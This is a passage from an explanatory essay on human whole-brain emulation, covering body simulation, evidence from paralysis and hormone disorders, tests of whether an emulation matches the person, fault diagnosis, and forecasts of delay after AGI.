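Vertebrates also have short feedback loops in the spinal cord and brainstem. Helen Yang, one of the study's lead authors, says she "would be shocked if this is unique to the fly", and her colleague Wei-Chung Allen Lee is looking for the same arrangement in mice, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. But the human cortex probably has more direct control than the fly result suggests. Almani and colleagues note that some neurons in the primate cortex may be only one or two synapses away from the muscles,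 and that these pathways are critical for skilled movement. A violinist's cortex may have adapted closely to one particular pair of hands, so a standard controller that is good enough for walking could still ruin the violinist's playing.

### What people can lose

Byrnes thinks this obstacle may be modest because people adapt to losing a gland or the use of their limbs. Locked-in syndrome is the most extreme form of paralysis for which there is good evidence. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move much except their eyes.

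For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues sent questionnaires to 197 French patients in 2007. Sixty-seven replied, and 39 of those replied again in 2013. They rated their lives on a scale where −5 was as bad as the worst period before the illness and +5 was as good as the best. The median was 1.5 in the first survey and 3 in the second. Of the 30 people who gave a rating both times, 21 said their lives were as good as before or better. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes another survey of 65 patients, in which 72 percent said they were happy, although only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

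These surveys probably make life with the syndrome look better than it is, since the unhappiest patients may be the least likely to reply. Even among the 2007 respondents, 27 percent had suicidal thoughts. Still, the results are good evidence that someone who can barely move can remain the same person and often find life worth living.

Locked-in syndrome and high spinal injuries are much weaker evidence about a brain without a body. Locked-in people lose most of their output but keep most of their input. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 49 percent of its 51 participants reported pain, so their bodies were still sending signals. A high spinal injury removes more sensation, but the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord and still connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut. In both conditions, blood still carries hormones to the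 brain, and the brain can still learn. Rousseau's patients had typically been locked in for about seven years by the first survey, which gave them a long time to adjust.

Guillain-Barré syndrome comes closer to cutting all the nerves at once. The immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which can disrupt sensation, movement and control of the organs. *Altered mental status in “Guillain‐Barré syndrome”* cites a study of critically ill adults in which almost a third had an altered mental state. Reported symptoms include vivid dreams, hallucinations and the feeling that the body is tilting. The problems peaked about a week after the illness began, tended to last another week, and were more common when the nerves controlling the organs were affected.

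The evidence from Guillain-Barré syndrome doesn't settle whether this is how a brain reacts to losing its body. Delirium affects 14 to 56 percent of hospital patients in general, according to López-Hernández, Briseño-Godinez and colleagues (2021), in *Inpatient Delirium in Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, so a third is not unusual for people who are seriously ill. *Neuropsychiatric manifestations in inflammatory neuropathies* describes eight patients, six of whom remembered hallucinations, which the doctors considered typical of intensive care.

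Experiments on sensory deprivation have a similar weakness. In the 1950s, volunteers at McGill University spent days lying in small rooms with frosted goggles and padded hands, and many began to hallucinate. This suggests that a brain needs varied input to work normally. But the volunteers could still feel themselves breathe and could leave when they wanted, while an emulation with no body would have much less input for much longer.

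Phantom limbs show that adaptation can also be incomplete. Most people who lose an arm or leg continue to feel it, often painfully, because the brain's model of the body still includes the limb. An emulation with no body might feel an entire phantom body.

Brain-computer interfaces are more encouraging. People with paralysis have learned to move cursors and robotic arms through electrodes in the brain, so a cortex can learn to use a new kind of output. Almani and colleagues describe experiments that changed how monkeys' neural activity moved a cursor. The monkeys learned the new mapping faster when it used combinations of activity that their neurons already tended to produce. An emulation team should therefore fit the interface to the brain's existing patterns as far as possible. The team could also read every simulated neuron, while the monkey researchers could read only the few near an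 electrode.

The best evidence on losing a gland comes from people whose adrenal glands don't make enough of the hormone cortisol. They take replacement tablets for life, and many still report fatigue and trouble with memory and concentration. Healthy glands release cortisol in pulses, with the largest in the morning, and tablets reproduce this pattern badly. *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue* (Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues, 2023) compared tablets with a pump that delivers the hormone in pulses. The 21 patients were assigned to take their usual daily dose each way for six weeks, in random order, and 20 completed both treatments.

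The pump made no difference on the main test, which measured how well patients recognised facial expressions. Accuracy on negative expressions was 59.6 percent with either treatment. But patients reported less fatigue and better mood on the pump, and they were about three percentage points more accurate at sorting unpleasant descriptions of personality. Some of these differences could be chance, because the trial was small and had many secondary measures. Taken at face value, the results suggest that people with the wrong hormone rhythm can think much as usual while feeling noticeably worse. A team that tested only an emulation's abilities could miss this problem.

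### An emulation with constant cortisol

A team might simplify the emulated body's blood by holding cortisol at its daily average. *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest human experiment. The researchers blocked cortisol production in 15 healthy young men and replaced it with about 20 milligrams a day, delivered in pulses by a pump, smoothly by a pump, or as tablets, for five days each. Morning vigour, fatigue and concentration differed between the schedules, as did how mood varied over the day and how brain regions worked together at rest. The researchers called these analyses exploratory.

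Even the smooth pump varied its rate with the time of day. It delivered 2 milligrams an hour from two to eight in the morning, but only 0.1 from eight in the evening to two at night. A constant supply of 20 milligrams a day is 0.83 milligrams an hour, less than half the early-morning rate and over eight times the late-evening rate.

Cortisol acts on two types of receptor in the brain, one of which responds to much lower levels than the other. If the level is c, and K is the level at which half of the receptors are occupied, the occupied share is

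c / (c + K).

The table uses the pump's rate in place of the level in the blood, with made-up values of K that differ tenfold.

| Receptor | Early morning, 2 mg an hour | Late evening, 0.1 mg an hour | Constant, 0.83 mg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (K = 0.1) | 95% | 50% | 89% |
| Less sensitive (K = 1) | 67% | 9% | 45% |

In this example, the less sensitive receptor normally swings between 9 and 67 percent each day. With constant cortisol it stays at 45 percent, so it never reaches its morning peak or its nightly low. The daily total is correct, but the receptor's level is far off at almost every hour.

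Both receptors matter for memory. *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* describes experiments with rats in a water maze. Blocking the less sensitive receptor after the rats had learned the maze prevented the memory from lasting, and blocking the more sensitive one affected how they retrieved the memory and searched the maze. Constant cortisol is a milder disturbance than blocking a receptor, so it might make the emulation's new memories only a little worse. *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency* links poorer cognition to a flatter daily cortisol rhythm and higher night-time cortisol, which night-shift conditions can produce. Night shifts also disturb sleep, so cortisol may not be the main cause.

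The emulated person might seem fine in a first interview but complain of tiredness a few days later. By then the team would also suspect its update rules and its substitute hypothalamus. Restoring the daily schedule would be easy to try, and if the tiredness went away, the cause would be fairly clear.

A fixed schedule would still leave out cortisol's response to events. Levels rise under stress, and people on replacement tablets have to take extra when they are ill. According to Russell and colleagues, the natural pulses arise because the pituitary and adrenal glands stimulate and restrain each other, so a fairly small model of the two glands might produce both the pulses and the response to stress. Researchers could also measure a volunteer's own rhythm before death. Russell's team measured its patients' rhythms by taking blood every ten minutes for 24 hours. But cortisol is one of the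 easier cases, because doctors have been replacing it for decades.

### A simulated body, a robot or a text window

The team can choose among three kinds of body:

| Body | What the team has to provide | How failure would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | Muscles, skin, organs, glands, a spinal cord and a world to move in | Clumsiness, strange sensations or gradual changes in mood |
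| Robot | A machine with motors and sensors, plus simulated organs and blood | Falls, collisions and dropped objects |
| Minimal interface | Text or speech, perhaps a camera, and a plausible value for every other bodily signal | Distress, hallucinations or withdrawal |

Simulating a realistic body is limited far more by biological knowledge than by computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating all of the body's roughly 600 muscles in detail would take about 100 trillion operations a second, and a convincing environment for all the senses several hundred trillion more. Around ten H100 chips could run both, compared with tens of thousands for the brain. Some of the software already exists. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, covers MyoSuite, a simulation environment for human movement, as well as work on rodents, zebrafish and flies. Touch and eating would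 be harder to simulate well than walking, because realistic touch may require a thousand updates a second and the taste of food also depends on its smell and texture.

The worm-brained fly shows that a well-trained body can make the wrong brain look right. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a proposed "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers in a virtual environment can't tell it from a living one. The test measures only outward behaviour, so a skilful controller could help a poor brain model pass. Unlike a fly, an emulated person could at least say that an arm feels wrong, so the team should get speech working early and avoid smoothing the person's movements so much that nobody notices an error.

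An emulation that controls a robot has to keep up with the physical world. If it runs at half speed, everything around it seems to happen twice as fast, and gravity seems four times as strong, because the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time. At the speed of the 2024 simulation, a robot that took one second to topple over would hit the floor after the emulation had experienced about 8 milliseconds, which is less time than a signal takes to travel from a person's foot to the brain. A simulated world avoids the problem because the team can slow it down to match the emulation. A slow emulation could perhaps steer a machine that stays upright by itself and waits for each command, but it couldn't walk, catch a ball or hold a normal conversation. If an emulation ran too fast, its limbs would seem to move very slowly.

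A minimal interface seems easiest to build, and the evidence from locked-in people seems to support using one. However, Rousseau and colleagues found that patients who relied on a yes-or-no code rated their lives lower than those who didn't. The difference was no longer clear once they adjusted for suicidal thoughts, but it is a reason to offer more than a text window if possible. The greater risk is leaving out the signals from the organs and the blood. The people who do well with paralysis all have a beating heart, working lungs and circulating hormones, and nobody has lived for years with none of the signals these produce.

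The fly demonstrations concentrated on legs. For a person, it would make more sense to start with a simulated body lying comfortably in bed, with normal breathing, a heartbeat, daily hormone rhythms and a voice. Engineers could build most of this body before the scan was finished and check it against measurements from living people. The emulated person could learn to walk later and say how it felt.

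## Testing whether the emulation is the person

An emulated person's reports about their new body would help a team find faults in it, but they are weak evidence that the emulation is the right person. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, noted that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. An unfaithful emulation might well express the same enthusiasm.

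A team has to show that the software works as a human brain, that it works as this particular person's brain, and that it still does so after months of learning. An emulation could pass the first test but fail the second if much of it was based on other people's tissue. It could also pass the first two tests in its first week but fail the third months later if its update rules were wrong.

### The minimum standard

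No accepted tests exist for any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's three main shared problems. They do define a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation at all. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website for their report, gives five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
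- It follows an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses.
- It includes different types of cell.
- Each neuron is at least a point neuron, which adds up all its input in one place.
- The model runs at the timescale of spikes.

Learning is not on the list, so a frozen emulation could qualify. A table in the full report seems stricter, because its most detailed level, labeled "minimal brain emulation", includes the growth and removal of connections. But that level also includes microsecond timing and neurons with several compartments, which would be a strange minimum and contradicts the acceptance of point neurons. The shorter list is probably the intended minimum.

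In the report, "approximately all" means 90 percent of neurons, and on the website it means 95 percent. The hypothalamus contains far less than 5 percent of the brain's neurons, so a model could meet either threshold without including it.

Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum does not show that a model is accurate. They rate a model's behaviour on separate scales, one of which is how long it can keep learning (not at all, for seconds, for days or for years). They also exclude the preservation of personality from the scope of their report. Their minimum therefore covers part of the first test and little of the other two.

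### Forty years of worm models

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, which they assembled from images of several worms. A living worm crawls, reverses, searches for lost food, follows chemical and temperature gradients, mates and sleeps. It also learns to avoid smells paired with something harmful, and no model reproduces all of these behaviors.

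OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, can simulate a worm's basic crawling. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated many values from other animals. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but receive nothing back from it.

BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team published in December 2024, simulates the feedback loop between a worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. Food in a simulated three-dimensional world activates sensory neurons, activity spreads to motor neurons, and 96 muscles bend the body, which changes how much food the worm senses next. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a simulation of all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues' *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a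 Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) reports that the working network has only 136: 15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons and 80 motor neurons, joined by 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and includes 14 types of ion channel.

The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed the neurons' branches, synapses or gap junctions, the network's activity changed and the worm moved forward less well, so its movement depended partly on the brain model.

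The agreement with real neurons is less impressive. The team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to match the transmitter its neuron releases. After this tuning, the mean squared error in the correlations between neurons was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

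BAAIWorm leaves out all neuropeptides, all learning, most behaviours and 166 neurons. It also isn't a copy of any particular worm. That matters even in such a uniform species, because 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

The worm's record is a warning, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible. For most of those forty years, researchers had no way to activate single neurons while watching the others. Boyden and Körding (2025) argue in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that there is still too little data for a whole-worm model, and that the existing data are hard to combine because the wiring, activity and molecular measurements come from different animals.

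### Why good behaviour proves little

*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* has since used BAAIWorm's neurons to control a robot. It left the worm's synapses unchanged and trained two pieces of software, one to turn camera images into signals for the sensory neurons and another to turn the motor neurons' activity into the robot's movements. The second also received visual information that had bypassed the worm's neurons. As with the worm brain that walked in a fly's body, success at the task reveals little about whether the brain model is accurate.

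Human conversation is no safer as a test, because language models can imitate particular people without any brain data. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and answered them again two weeks later. Park and colleagues gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to predict that person's survey answers.

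The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added other survey answers to the interviews. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the participants' own consistency.

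| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

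The 85 percent is less remarkable given that anyone could score 75 percent by always giving the most common answer. This survey would also be nearly useless for testing an emulation. With 150 questions, chance alone typically moves one person's score by about 3 points, and the best language model scores only about 4 points below the person. The team therefore couldn't tell from one score which of the two it was testing.

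Choices with real consequences may be more revealing. In economic games played for money, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions. The average error was 0.29 with them, 0.27 with basic facts alone, and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

Questions about private memories would be better still. Suppose a volunteer answers 20 four-option questions about events that no document or recording mentions. An imitator would get about five right by guessing, while the person might get 18. If the emulation got 17, that would be strong evidence that its memories came from the scan, provided nobody had given it the answers.

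### Tests that are harder to fake

Testing a model against neural recordings that were not used to build it is stricter than testing its behaviour, but a model can pass without representing how one neuron affects another. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a worm model that predicted an animal's movement from a neural recording withheld from training, even though the model treats neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known.

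Exact predictions also become impractical quickly. Another model, trained on recordings from 284 worms, can predict their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Over months, an emulation could only match a person's general patterns, such as how often neurons fire, how closely groups of them synchronise and how the network responds to a stimulus. Linssen and Koene recommend using a set of such measures, because two networks this complicated can't be compared with a single number.

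A better way to check the mechanism is to interfere with it. Boyden and Körding suggest removing an ion channel or stimulating a neuron in a model worm, then doing the same to living worms. A team could also scramble the model's wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did with a fly model, and see whether it still produces the same behaviour.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these methods to a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord. The model has 172,433 neurons, uses the same settings that Shiu and colleagues had used for the brain alone, and was not trained. The researchers chose 15 neural pathways with known roles and wrote down what would count as success before each test. Seven passed, meaning that the signal got through, disappeared when the researchers shuffled the wiring, and had the effect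 expected from living flies.

They then connected the model to a virtual body through two fixed rules and had it search for 32 odour sources among obstacles. The mushroom body in the table is a part of the fly's brain that helps it learn about smells.

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring, with the same number of connections for each neuron | 18% |
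| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The first fly's leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

These controls show that the wiring and the senses mattered, which Eon's demonstration of a virtual fly could not. But even a virtual fly that found 95 percent of the odours had an internal error, which only a test of an individual neuron revealed. When the researchers activated a steering neuron on one side, the virtual fly turned away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it.

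One failure also revealed a connection missing from the wiring data. The signal for an escape jump reached the neuron that triggers the jump but not the motor neuron after it. In living flies, a gap junction joins these two cells. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection to stand in for it, the motor neuron responded.

If an emulation is tested against a network with shuffled wiring, the comparison has to be fair. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that the number and weight of connections govern the overall response of a fly larva's brain, while the exact wiring governs where inputs go. A shuffled network that keeps the same number and weight of connections could therefore pass a test of overall activity.

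A second person's scan would be a more demanding control for an emulated person than a random network, which any human brain would outperform. The team would run the second scan with the same software, body and substitute parts as the first. If both emulations sounded like the first person, the personality would be coming from something other than the scan.

### Evidence to collect before death

A researcher with a puzzling fly result can test another fly, but scanning a person's brain destroys the only original. The team has to collect everything it will want for comparison while the volunteer is alive:

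| What to collect | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests of memory, attention, language and planning | Whether the emulation has the person's strengths and weaknesses |
| Sealed answers about private events | Whether memories came through the scan |
| How fast the person learns and forgets new material over months | The update rules |
| Effects of measured doses of a few safe drugs | Receptors and other molecules |
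| Brain activity at rest, in sleep and during tasks | Fast signalling |
| Movement, reaction times, sleep and hormone rhythms | The body and its links to the brain |

The emulation should match the volunteer's results, even where it could do better. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. The volunteer needs to take each test several times, because nobody can judge a difference between the emulation's results and the volunteer's without knowing how much the volunteer's own results normally vary. The first tests should come well before any final illness, which could change the results.

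Volunteers who write down private memories as sealed test answers also rehearse those memories, which might therefore survive better than the rest of their past. Relatives could add questions about shared events that the volunteer has not recently discussed, although the relatives' memories may be wrong.

Drug tests are informative only if the emulation includes the molecules that the drug acts on, and brain activity can be a poor guide to those molecules. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) warn that matching large-scale signals doesn't identify a unique molecular cause. They review models that replace each brain region with averages over its neurons. Such a model can produce activity like that of an anaesthetised brain, although it contains no individual's memories. Implanted electrodes would give more detail than large-scale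 signals, but only from a tiny part of the brain.

The passage of time is the hardest thing to prepare for. The best available comparison for how much an emulation changes in its first six months is how much the person changed over earlier six-month periods. Linssen and Koene also expect that becoming an emulation would itself change someone's personality, desires and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately after it starts, before it has had time to react to its situation.

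### From mice to a human volunteer

Researchers can record from mice in ways that they can't with people, and can keep similar animals alive for comparison. A test plan might go as follows:

1. Teach each mouse that food is in one of eight places in a maze. Record its brain activity and its responses to drugs, then scan the brain. A second team, which does not know the right place, builds the emulation and sees where it looks for food.
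2. Teach the emulated mice something new and test them for weeks against living littermates that had the same lessons.
3. Deliberately damage a working mouse emulation in different ways and record the symptoms.
4. Record from pieces of human brain that surgeons have had to remove, scan them and check whether the models predict the recordings.
5. Emulate a human volunteer, first for minutes, then for days and finally for months, repeating the tests that the person took in life.

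The first step is much cheaper if each emulated mouse chooses among eight places instead of two. With eight places, three mice would all choose correctly by luck only once in 512 attempts. Matching those odds with two places would take nine mice. Schons thinks a mouse map could cost $100 million, and at that price three maps would cost $300 million and nine would cost $900 million.

Emulating mice would test memory, learning and much of the scanning method, but not language, memories of a life story or human social drives. Some faults would therefore first appear in the human volunteer's emulation.

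### Faults that look alike

When an emulation behaves strangely, the symptom should suggest where to look:

| Fault | Likely symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synapses | Missing old memories | Trace the original images again |
| Missing molecules | Wrong responses to drugs, or circuits that stay silent | Stain the preserved tissue again, if possible |
| Wrong update rules | A normal start, then unusual learning or forgetting | Try different rules from the same saved state |
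| Lossy conversion | Memories that fade or blur after a few days | Run an unconverted copy |
| Wrong substitute part | Changed desires, moods or habits | Exchange the part |
| Poor body | Clumsiness, tiredness or strange sensations | Change only the body |
| Time steps that are too long | Neurons firing in unnatural unison | Shorten the steps |

Linssen and Koene describe the first and last of these symptoms. The others follow from how each part works, and no emulation has yet been good enough to confirm them.

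Several faults would be hard to tell apart. If memories faded after a few days, the cause could be a wrong update rule, a molecule that nobody measured, or a conversion that dropped something like the hidden stable level in the two-synapse example. Running an unconverted copy would show whether the conversion was at fault only if the scan had captured that level. Otherwise, memories would fade in both copies. Tiredness and low mood could come from flat cortisol, a poor substitute hypothalamus, missing receptors, or an ordinary reaction to learning that one has died.

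To tell such faults apart, the team can save the emulation's state, change one part and run it again. Suppose a fault takes three months to appear, and the team suspects the conversion, the update rules, a substitute part and the body. Running the original and four versions, each with one of these changed, for three months at human speed would cost about $1.5 billion, at $136,000 an hour for each uncompressed emulation. If a trained substitute had learned to compensate for another fault, correcting either one alone could make the emulation worse. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes would cost about $4.7 billion and put 16 copies of the person through the experiment.

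Emulating mice would be a far cheaper way to learn what each fault looks like. By the website's figures, a mouse emulation needs 5 to 10 million billion operations a second, or about 75 to 150 H100 chips. Running one for three months would cost roughly $300,000 to $650,000, so a team could afford hundreds of deliberately damaged versions. Researchers would struggle to recognise low mood in a mouse, but they could readily detect a fading memory of the maze.

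Missing molecules would remain the hardest fault to diagnose, because the team would have no correct version to swap in. If the preserved tissue no longer held them, the team could only rule out the other explanations one by one.

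## Estimating the delay after AGI

Ruling out faults one by one could take longer than scanning the brain did. The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of measuring update rules also includes a schedule for the work that has to come first. The schedule starts on the day AGI arrives and assumes that the AI soon becomes superintelligent, so analysing data takes almost no time.

| Step | Fastest | Slowest | What takes the time |
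|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3 months | 12 months | Growing two to four batches of neurons |
| Test the method on mice | 2 months | 4 months | Scanning at least one brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour |
| Scan the person | 2 months | 4 months | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months | |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A mouse emulation is of little use until the team has some update rules to run, and nobody should destroy a human brain using a method that has failed on a mouse.

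The memo's other figures don't quite match this schedule. Its author estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time and the team spends around $10 billion on equipment. That total is possible only if some steps overlap. More realistically, the author thinks the work could easily take over a year. Yet the summary gives a figure of several years, which no step in the schedule explains. The extra time would have to come from failures, which the memo mentions without totaling the delays they would cause, or from caution, such as testing on monkeys before people.

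The schedule also allows very little time for slow faults to appear. A mouse trial of two to four months can't reveal a problem that takes six months to develop, unless the emulation runs faster than real time. At five times normal speed, six months of a mouse's life would take about 37 days. Living mice can't be sped up, so the team would need six months of records from comparison animals before the trial began.

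### What AI can and cannot speed up

Tracing neurons is the step that AI has already changed most. According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER program reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would cut the checking for a human brain from 300 billion hours to 3.75 billion, which is still a year's work for nearly two million people, so AI would have to take over the checking entirely. AGI could presumably do so, since people do this work on a screen. The automatic tracing that precedes it needs little computing power. Based on the memo's figures, the less demanding of two current methods would take about 33 years on one H100 chip, or 12 days on a thousand.

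Mapping a fly's brain still takes a lot of human work. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that researchers and volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the map of a female fly's brain. The later map by Bates and colleagues, which includes the nerve cord, took about 30. That raised the rate from roughly 4,200 neurons per person-year to 5,300, although the two teams may not have checked their neurons equally thoroughly. In September 2026, Google Research wrote that verifying and labeling the neurons in a fly brain map still requires years of human effort. It also reported that training PATHFINDER partly on synthetic neurons had made it faster and more accurate, but the male fly map came from a decade-long partnership.

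The same announcement also reports progress on update rules. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain and combined the wiring map with other data to produce what Google Research calls the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one circuit, but it suggests that static maps can help researchers work out how synapses change. AI could also help by choosing more informative experiments and finding faster ways to simulate synapses.

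The speed of biological processes limits most of the remaining work, such as growing human neurons in a dish and watching slow changes in them. Before imaging a human brain by expansion microscopy, technicians or robots would have to cut it into about 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes, then wait for gels to set and antibodies to soak in. More robots could treat more cubes at once, but the memo estimates that the chemical preparation would still take at least several weeks.

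Even with the faster optics, the team would also need about 64,000 microscopes to image a brain in three months. The world currently makes a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year. The memo assumes that factories can build the 64,000 while other researchers learn the update rules and test mice, which gives the factories between 5 and 16 months. If suppliers couldn't deliver enough cameras and lasers by then, the human scan would have to wait.

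According to the memo, even a superintelligence is unlikely to find a fundamentally better way to scan. X-rays can image preserved brain tissue in fine detail without slicing it, but so far only in samples tens of micrometres across. At current speeds, imaging a human brain this way would take millions of years. Another method labels each neuron with a DNA barcode and reads the connections with a gene sequencer, but a virus would first have to infect every neuron in a living brain.

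In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei is more hopeful about getting around such limits. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology and neuroscience. He accepts that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that many experiments have to follow one another, but he thinks biology is often slow because too few people have the right idea. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes generally.

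He therefore expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work at the first attempt. A new technique might still shorten a step that looks fixed today, for example by letting researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

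### Adding the setbacks

The memo's schedule allows no time for a scan that misses something, memories that don't survive the move to chips, or a brain part that nobody can copy properly. The table below adds these setbacks. All of the probabilities and most of the delays are illustrative.

| Setback | Extra months if it happens | Chance | Average extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse trial reveals a missing marker | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
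| The human scan lacks a marker that is still in the tissue | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| The human scan lacks a marker that is gone from the tissue | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Conversion loses memories | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| A substitute part makes the person drift | 36 | 40% | 14.4 |
| The body doesn't suit the brain | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 22.8 |

A missing marker is quite likely because there are so many candidates. A contributor to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one proposed emulation project, bets that at least dozens of very different membrane proteins affect how neurons process information. If 36 proteins matter and the team has a 98 percent chance of handling each one correctly, its chance of handling them all correctly is 0.98³⁶, or about 48 percent. The odds would be much better if, as Seung has suggested, the brain has only a few hundred cell types and each type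 behaves much the same everywhere. The team could then work out most of a cell's proteins from its type.

If the team found the gap during the mouse trial, they would grow another batch of neurons to learn what the molecule does, then repeat the trial. If they found it only after scanning a human brain, and a marker had survived in the tissue, they would have to stain and image the tissue again. If the preparation had destroyed the marker, they would have to find another volunteer, spend most of a year testing that person's memory and learning, and scan again. This would produce an emulation of the second volunteer, and the first might never be emulated.

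The estimate of nine months for conversion assumes that the memories take three months to fade noticeably and that designing and testing another format takes six more. A team that could copy every neuron and synapse instead would avoid this delay. Problems with the body might be quicker to fix because most repairs are to software, but the emulated person would still need time to adapt.

The figure for substitutes is based on research into the oxytocin neurons that fire together in bursts during breastfeeding. Researchers took about three decades to reproduce those bursts in a model, so at ten times the speed they would have taken about three years. AI could study hundreds of circuits at once, so the delay would depend on the slowest one, which might well be a circuit for human social instincts.

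The midpoint of the memo's schedule is 13.5 months. Adding the average setbacks brings it to about 36 months. If the setbacks are independent, the team has about an 8 percent chance of avoiding all six.

However, the three-year average is a poor guide to what would happen, because the delay averages about 22 months if no substitute drifts and about 58 months if one does. If researchers could understand the troublesome circuit in six months, the overall average would drop to two years, a far bigger change than removing any other row would make.

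The delays from these setbacks wouldn't simply add up. The team could save time by repairing a body while other researchers worked on a circuit. Setbacks might well occur together, though, because a team that doesn't understand a circuit is less likely to know which molecules it uses. That would make a project with few setbacks, or with many, more likely than the table implies.

### Why the forecasts differ

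Published forecasts range from a near tie to several decades, partly because they start from different points and predict different things.

| Forecaster | Expected timing | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Close to a tie with AGI, or possibly years later | The AGI is brain-like, and a human connectome already exists |
| The memo's author | About six months to several years after AGI | Superintelligent AI, and billions of dollars for equipment |
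| Schons | The late 2040s, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years | A generic human brain, and earlier success with a small animal |
| Amodei | Probably outside the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Biology moves about ten times as fast as it does now |

Schons gives a calendar date, so his forecast is hard to compare with the others. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, then a human one for tens of billions. Both depend on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish. He expects AI to help a great deal with some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

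A simple formula shows why the physical steps matter so much. If a project would normally take T years, physical waiting makes up a share p of that time, and AI does everything else k times faster, the new duration is

T × (p + (1 − p)/k).

The late 2040s are about 22 years away. Suppose AI does everything except physical waiting 100 times faster. If waiting makes up 5 percent of the 22 years, the project takes 1.3 years. At 20 percent it takes 4.6 years, and at 50 percent it takes 11. Even an infinitely fast AI would reduce the last figure only slightly. People who agree about how capable AI will be could therefore still disagree by a decade about when emulation will arrive, because they assume different amounts of waiting.

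Amodei considers uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" but thinks it probably won't happen within the decade he discusses. This is puzzling at first, given how much he expects AI to speed up biology. Making the whole project ten times faster would reduce 22 years to just over two. Even if 20 to 50 years were added first to allow for Schons's margin of error, the project would take about four to seven years, which is still within the decade.

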